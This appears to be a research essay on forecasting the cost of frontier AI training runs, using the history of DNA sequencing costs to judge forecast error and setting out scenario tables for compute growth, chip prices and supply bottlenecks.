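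The timing suggests that computing made cheap sequencing possible but did not determine how fast costs fell. Sequencing costs fell by 82% a year from 2007 to 2011 and barely changed from 2012 to 2014, while the price of computing did not change as abruptly. NHGRI's figures also leave out computing equipment and most data analysis, so cheaper computers could reduce the recorded cost only through the sequencing machines and the first stage of processing.

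### Which AI cost a genome resembles

A genome is a fixed product, so the cost of sequencing one most resembles the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability. Both equal the price of a unit of work times the amount of work needed. For a genome, this is the price per megabase times the genome's size in megabases times the coverage. For AI, it is the price per FLOP times the number of FLOP a model needs to reach that level.

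Parallel machines raised the coverage of each genome fivefold, so the cost of a genome fell less than the cost of a megabase. AI models, by contrast, need less arithmetic each year to do the same task. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given benchmark score about threefold a year, and that the price falls five- to tenfold a year in total. Multiplying the threefold fall from algorithms by Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 for chips gives about 4.5, just below their range. Competition between sellers may account for some of the remainder.

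A second measurement shows a slower price decline. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracks the list prices of AI models from February 2024 to October 2026, using a regression that controls for capability, speed and the amount of text a model can take in. At constant quality, prices fell by 71% a year, or by half in under seven months.

The posted prices of model versions already on sale did not fall. Customers saved money by switching to newer versions. Similarly, laboratories that keep Illumina's older machines pay more per base than those using the newest.

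Buyers of computing and buyers of DNA sequencing use the savings differently. In the same data, the average price that customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year. In logarithms, that is about 15% of the fall in the constant-quality price, so customers took the other 85% as better or faster models. A laboratory that orders a human genome at 30-fold coverage wants much the same thing as it did in 2010, and it gets most of the improvement as a lower price.

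AI prices at constant quality are now falling about as fast as the cost of sequencing a genome did between 2007 and 2011. After 2011, the decline in sequencing cost slowed to 16% a year. Declines of 71% or 82% a year can therefore end while an industry is large, well funded and growing, but one case is not enough to predict how long the rapid decline in AI prices will last.

The resemblance between DNA sequencing and computing holds only for the cost of a fixed capability. A FLOP is closer to a megabase of raw sequence, while a frontier training run is more like a whole sequencing programme, whose cost depends on how much its sponsors decide to spend. The NHGRI-funded centres spent about the same each quarter while the cost of a megabase fell by a factor of thousands. AI developers have chosen to spend more as compute gets cheaper, and Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running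 frontier models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year. The cost curve for one genome doesn't show how much either group chose to spend.

### Using the DNA record to judge error

The best reason to keep DNA in the forecast is that it helps show how uncertain the forecast should be. Sequencing costs broke from their trend twice in a decade, first falling faster and then beginning to level off, and neither break was visible in the earlier cost data. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to be more volatile. AI chips improve quickly and have a short record, so errors in forecasting their costs should resemble those for other fast-improving technologies.

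Technologies whose costs fall faster do tend to have more volatile rates of decline, but DNA sequencing makes this relationship look stronger than it is. Sequencing lies far from the other 52 technologies on Farmer and Lafond's chart and makes the fitted line steeper. Refitting the line to their rounded figures without sequencing lowers the slope from 0.76 to about 0.55 and the implied volatility for AI chips from 0.32 to about 0.26. Their second fit, on logarithmic scales, also gives 0.26, even with sequencing included.

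With the lower figure, the three-year error factor for AI chips falls from 2.2 to 1.9. Compute that costs $100 at the end of 2025 would then cost between $16 and $58 at the end of 2028, instead of between $13 and $68. That difference is a fair measure of how much the DNA record affects the range.

Trends in computing have broken too, as when improvements in clock speeds and transistor costs slowed. Farmer and Lafond also cite studies of computers over long periods in which improvement sped up, and they suggest that a constant rate may be a good approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. But computing has had no recent fall in cost as large as the one in DNA sequencing. That fall came from a switch to parallel machines, and GPUs already do thousands of operations at once, so a similar leap in AI hardware seems less likely.

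The case for ignoring DNA altogether is that its costs fell for different reasons, it is one unrepresentative series, and chips have long records of their own. Carlson made the first point in 2016 when he warned that with analogies "the unwary may miss differences that are just as important as the similarities". That point rules out using DNA's rate of decline to forecast compute costs. It is a weaker objection to using the size of DNA's forecast errors, because Farmer and Lafond's formula uses no information about causes and still described the errors for chemicals, beer and transistors.

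DNA sequencing is unrepresentative, so it should count as one technology among many, as it does in the reference-class calculation. Sequencing then has little influence on the result.

The strongest objection to using DNA evidence is that 38 years of transistor costs are better evidence about chips than any amount of DNA data. But cheaper transistors explain only a small part of the recent gain in AI price-performance, and Epoch AI's record of what buyers pay starts in 2023. Forecasts therefore need some outside evidence, and memory chips are a better source than DNA. Farmer and Lafond have 37 years of memory prices, with a drift of −0.45, close to that of AI chips, and a volatility of 0.38, well above that of transistors. Memory is also part of the cost of making an AI chip. Using its volatility gives a three-year range of $12 to $78, wider than the range that includes sequencing.

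## What this means for forecasting AI training costs

DNA costs could help forecast only one part of an AI training bill, the price of compute, and that is not the most uncertain part. Developers also decide how much compute to use, and their growing use of it has raised the cost of frontier training runs far more than cheaper chips have lowered it.

### What makes up the cost

The cost of a training run has three parts:

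Training cost = (compute used ÷ compute bought per dollar) + energy + staff

Compute used is the number of FLOP in the final training run. It depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data, and is limited by what the developer's chips can do in the time available.

The compute a dollar buys depends on a chip's speed, the share of that speed a real run achieves, and the chip's hourly price. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation model of AI investment and economic growth, puts an H100's speed at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If training reaches a third of that, the chip does 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At $2.40 an hour, the one-year contract price in April 2026, a dollar buys 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $200 million.

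A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value during training. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, count that loss as a cost of each training run. They multiply the price of a chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, and they assume the total loses about 28% of its value each year because newer chips are better. A $30,000 H100 therefore costs about $60,500 with this equipment, and loses $2.23 of value an hour when new and 85 cents an hour after three years.

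By that formula, the run that costs a renter $200 million would cost the owner of three-year-old H100s about $70 million. But the owner could have rented those chips out at $2.40 an hour. The formula also assumes that old chips steadily lose value, but the rent on H100s rose in early 2026. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud rents were on average about twice as high as those based on ownership, although both grew at nearly the same rate.

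Electricity is a small part of training costs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, uses 10 cents of electricity an hour. Chip rental prices already include electricity, so a forecaster who uses them should not add it again.

Staff costs are much larger. Cottier and colleagues studied the development of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3. Pay for researchers and engineers, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%.

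The staff share of costs barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4 because the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284 as the hardware bill grew. Team size cannot keep pace with hardware spending for long. Compute costs could grow another hundredfold, but a team of 28,000 researchers working on one model is hard to imagine. Unless pay rises enormously, the staff share will shrink, so the projections below leave it out.

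Those percentages cover the whole project, including experiments and failed runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. GPT-4's hardware cost about $90 million over the whole project, compared with about $40 million for the final run. More recent evidence, partly from the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, suggests the true multiple is in the upper part of that range. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Even an accurate forecast of the final run's cost can therefore cover less than half of what a new model costs to develop.

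### What the largest runs have cost so far

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose costs are harder to estimate, raises the rate to about 3-fold a year.

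GPT-4 was the most expensive of these models, at $40 million in March 2023. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from there, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Using the ends of the 90% interval for the growth rate gives $560 million and $2.3 billion.

The forecast's target date is close, but estimates for 2026 differ so widely that it is hard to tell whether the forecast was right. The table compares four figures for the largest training run in mid-2026.

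| Basis | Cost of the largest run, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Costliest run in Epoch AI's model database | about $400 million |
| GPT-4's cost, growing 2.4-fold a year | $740 million |
| GPT-4's cost, growing 3.5-fold a year | $2.6 billion |
| Remark by Cisco's president | $3 billion to $5 billion |

The first figure comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks the record cost of a training run in Epoch AI's database and finds that it has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Tenfold in 40 months is 2.0-fold a year, the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' interval. This rate is probably too low, because the database has cost estimates for only some models and developers now publish little about their largest runs. A more expensive new model does not raise the record if its cost can't be estimated.

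The 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The same page gives 5-fold yearly growth since 2020 in the compute used to train frontier language models. Dividing that by the 1.49-fold yearly rise in performance per dollar gives 3.4-fold yearly growth in costs, so the two estimates roughly agree, although they cover different years. But a trend fitted to many models need not match the cost of GPT-4, which may have been unusually expensive for its time.

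The last row is the weakest evidence. The Chinese financial news item *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, from 华尔街见闻, reports that Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion. Cisco sells networking equipment to data centres, and Patel may have meant the whole development budget rather than the final training run.

AI companies could afford a $4 billion training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, such a run would use about five weeks of spending. OpenAI's compute spending has grown 3-fold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. These totals also include the cost of serving customers, so they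 only give an upper limit on the cost of a training run.

The billion-dollar forecast was probably about right. The published estimates below that figure are the most likely to omit the newest models.

### Four years ahead

The next table projects the cost of the largest run in mid-2030, starting from $400 million in mid-2026. A forecaster who prefers a starting figure of $4 billion can multiply every entry by ten.

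In the first row, training compute grows 5-fold a year, continuing the trend since 2020. In the second, it grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The columns differ in how quickly compute gets cheaper: not at all, at the rate for all GPUs from 2006 to 2021 (a doubling of performance per dollar every 2.46 years), or at the 49% a year measured since 2023.

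| Growth of training compute | No gain in performance per dollar | Doubling every 2.46 years | 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | $250 billion | $81 billion | $51 billion |
| 2.5-fold a year | $16 billion | $5.1 billion | $3.2 billion |

The cost differs 16-fold between the rows, but only about 5-fold between the first and last columns and about 3-fold between the first and middle columns. Much of the literature on compute prices is a dispute over whether chips improve by 33% or 49% a year, a difference that changes the four-year cost by a factor of 1.6.

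The price forecast is also uncertain. With a volatility of 0.32 and a record of two and three-quarter years, the formula for time trends gives an error factor of 2.7 at four years. The $3.2 billion forecast becomes a range of $1.2 billion to $8.7 billion, and the $51 billion forecast becomes a range of $19 billion to $138 billion. The ranges do not overlap, so even a poor forecast of compute growth is more useful for predicting the cost than a good forecast of chip prices.

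Neither the growth rate of training compute nor that of chip supply is safe to extrapolate. If training compute grows 5-fold a year while the supply of new computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year. If the largest run used 1% of the new supply in 2026, the largest run in 2030 would need 16%.

Hardware costs support the same conclusion. A developer has to buy or rent a whole cluster, even though only part of the cluster's value counts toward the cost of one run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the cost of the run. At that ratio, a $51 billion run in 2030 would need about $1 trillion of hardware, roughly what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year, based on a figure from Epoch AI. A developer could train for longer on fewer chips. A year-long run would use up about 28%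 of the hardware's value, so the cluster would have to cost about $180 billion.

The slower growth rate in the table is much easier to pay for. A $3.2 billion run would need about $63 billion of hardware at GPT-4's ratio. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building and equipping a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so $63 billion is less than the cost of two. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. Anthropic's stock-market filing allows for up to $567 billion of compute spending, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Growth between the two rates looks more likely than growth at either, and the faster rate looks likely to become unsustainable first.

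### If compute prices broke as sequencing costs did

The next table applies sequencing's two breaks in trend to the price of compute, starting again from a $400 million run.

| Price of compute over four years | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as it has since 2023 | $3.2 billion | $51 billion |
| Falls 16% a year, like sequencing from 2011 to 2015 | $7.8 billion | $125 billion |
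| Falls 82% a year, like sequencing from 2007 to 2011 | $17 million | $270 million |

If AI compute costs followed the slowdown in sequencing costs, training would be 2.5 times as expensive as the trend forecast, which is within the ordinary error range. If they followed the collapse, training would be 187 times cheaper than the forecast, and a run with 625 times today's compute would cost less than today's largest run. These figures use the cost per genome. The cost per megabase fell five times as far.

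The bottom row is almost certainly wrong as a forecast of spending, even if the price of compute collapsed. AI developers would probably spend the savings on more compute, as NHGRI's centres spent theirs on sequencing more DNA. A developer that had planned to spend $3.2 billion would get 187 times as many FLOP for the same money, so a price collapse would cause a much larger error in a forecast of training compute than in a forecast of training cost.

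Two other costs would limit the benefit. Electricity is 2% to 6% of development costs today but would become the main cost if chips got 900 times cheaper without using much less energy per FLOP. Developers' existing clusters would also lose 82% of their value in a year instead of 28%.

### When large orders raise the price

All the projections so far assume that the price of compute doesn't depend on how much developers buy. That is roughly true for small orders, but the world cannot triple its output of AI chips in a year at a constant price, because new chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and their suppliers also need time to expand.

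*GATE* includes an equation for this. Let *g* be the compute bought in a year as a fraction of the compute that already exists. The average price, relative to the price without any bottleneck, is:

[(1 + *ag*)^*χ* − 1] / (*χag*)

The parameter *a* sets how soon bottlenecks begin to matter, and *χ* sets how steeply they raise the price. When *g* is close to zero, the expression equals 1, so there is no surcharge. Epoch AI considers values of *χ* above 2, at which the total bill rises more than quadratically with the rate of buying.

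With *a* = 0.2 and *χ* = 3, values chosen only to illustrate the equation, buyers who add 50% to the stock in a year pay 10% more than normal. Buyers who add 150% pay an average of 33% more than normal, and 69% more for the last chips they buy. Epoch AI supports the shape of the curve with evidence about factories and supply chains, but the equation is assumed rather than fitted to chip prices.

The rise in H100 rents and memory prices in early 2026 is consistent with large buyers' combined orders pushing up market prices. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of the components in AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a memory shortage raises the cost of the whole chip. A single large buyer can still get a discount from the higher market price, as the low rates on five-year contracts show.

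This complicates the learning-curve model, in which faster buying makes compute cheaper. Suppose the learning rate is 12% and a boom raises the growth of cumulative sales from 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year. After one year, the extra learning makes compute 9% cheaper than it would have been without the boom. But the bottleneck makes it 21% more expensive, using the illustrative parameters and ignoring chips that wear out. Together, the two effects raise the price by about 10%.

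The surcharge stays at 21% for as long as the boom lasts, while the learning gains accumulate. The two effects cancel out by the second year, and by the fourth compute is 17% cheaper than it would have been without the boom. The learning gains remain after the boom ends and the surcharge disappears. A forecast based on a learning curve can therefore get the direction of the boom's effect on prices wrong for the next year or two and still be right over five.

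The surcharge also distorts estimates of the learning rate, making them too low if the curve is fitted during a rush and too high if it is fitted as the rush ends. This may explain a little of the jump in the fitted learning rate for AI chips after mid-2024, when the rush of 2023 had eased and the H100 was getting slightly cheaper, although most of the jump came from the arrival of Blackwell.

### The cost of a fixed level of capability

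Most of the evidence that a fixed level of capability is getting cheaper concerns the cost of using a finished model.

Gundlach and colleagues collected model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. They then estimated how fast the bill fell for a given score, counting only models that were not beaten on both price and score by an earlier one. The result, a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, is less precise than it looks:

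| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes no fall in prices. The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. On the science questions, the price of achieving the best scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

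Roodman and Bye (2026), a later study of more recent models, found a faster decline in price, 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. But the decline in the price of a given score slows over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Forecasters who extend the early rate will repeat the mistake in the 2012 sequencing forecasts.

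Roodman and Bye also say the decline is four times faster than the decline in DNA sequencing costs. On a logarithmic scale, a 13-fold yearly fall is 4.4 times the average rate since 2001 in NHGRI's data, which is consistent with their claim, but only 1.5 times the rate between 2007 and 2011.

None of these prices is the cost of training. A developer can make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training, or save on training and have the model use more compute on each question. In *GATE*, roughly 10 to 100 times more compute in use can replace about 10 times more compute in training. The price of using a given capability can therefore fall while the cost of training a model to that level stays the same or rises.

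For training, Epoch AI relies on three studies of how much compute a neural network needs to reach a fixed accuracy. That amount halved every 9 to 16 months, or fell 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold gain from better chips gives a combined gain of 2.5- to 3.8-fold a year.

At those rates, the $40 million cost of GPT-4's final training run in March 2023 would have dropped to between $0.8 million and $2.5 million by March 2026. This range is calculated, not a recorded price, and it excludes the experiments needed to find the better method. Over the same three years, a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall would have cut the cost of using a model of a given quality by a factor of 125 to 1,000. Applying that rate to training would put the cost of matching GPT-4 as low as $40,000.

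The training rate is the right one for estimating how soon smaller developers could afford what only the largest can afford today. At that rate, matching a $400 million run would cost $10 million after about three to four years.

### One, five and fifteen years ahead

In a one-year forecast, the main source of error is uncertainty about what training runs cost now. Estimates for the largest run in 2026 range from $400 million to $5 billion, while a year of growth multiplies the cost by only 1.7 to 3.4. Uncertainty about the price of compute adds an error factor of about 1.5. Forecasters should therefore put most of their effort into finding out what current runs cost and which clusters will be used for the next ones.

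A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so developers have already started work on next year's largest clusters. A forecaster can therefore estimate next year's training costs by counting the chips, estimating how many months they will train, and multiplying by the contract price for that kind of chip. This doesn't require a learning curve or a time trend, because the next generation of chips and its prices are mostly public. In the year after a surge in orders, it is safer to assume that chip rents stay flat or rise. Developers' disclosures may also help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its compute.

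Over five years, the growth of compute matters most. If it is 5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the final cost is 32 times higher, while the error in the price is a factor of 3.3 in either direction. The time trend is the better model for the price, because a learning curve would also need a forecast of chip sales. A forecaster could assume that training compute grows 5-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second, 3-fold in the third and 2.5-fold in each of the last two. Starting from $400 million, a training run would then cost about $20 billion in mid-2031, with a range of $6 billion to $68 billion from the error in the price alone.

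Any such figure should be checked against what someone could pay. At GPT-4's ratio of hardware cost to training cost, a $20 billion run would need about $400 billion of hardware, or ten to eleven gigawatt-scale data centres. That is extremely expensive but not far from what the largest companies are planning. Simply extending 5-fold growth gives a $170 billion run that would need $3.4 trillion of hardware, which is more than anyone could pay.

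Compute trends are useless for forecasting training costs fifteen years ahead. At 5-fold annual growth, the largest run in 2041 would cost more than 200 times the world's current yearly output, even if chips kept improving by 49% a year. At 2.5-fold growth it would cost a little under $1 trillion, which is conceivable, but only because we assumed a slower rate.

Chip prices are not much easier to forecast. The error factor reaches 23 in each direction, and physical limits start to matter. *GATE* assumes that hardware improves more slowly as it nears a maximum. If that maximum were 1,000 times today's performance per dollar, chips would improve 5.7-fold in five years, compared with 7.3-fold with no limit. Over fifteen years they would improve 55-fold, compared with nearly 400-fold.

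Extending the Sanger-era trend in DNA sequencing costs from October 2007 to May 2022 gives about $14,000 per genome, 27 times the actual cost. A five-year forecast from the same date was 126 times the actual cost. The longer forecast was closer only because costs first fell much faster than the trend and then much more slowly, which nobody could have counted on.

The better method for forecasts fifteen years ahead is to start with a budget. A forecaster can estimate how much a company or government might be willing to spend on one run, perhaps as a share of national output, then use a wide range of prices to calculate how much compute that would buy. If the trend and its error factor are right, $100 billion would buy between 17 and 9,000 times as much compute as it does today. The lower part of that range is more likely if hardware is approaching a limit.
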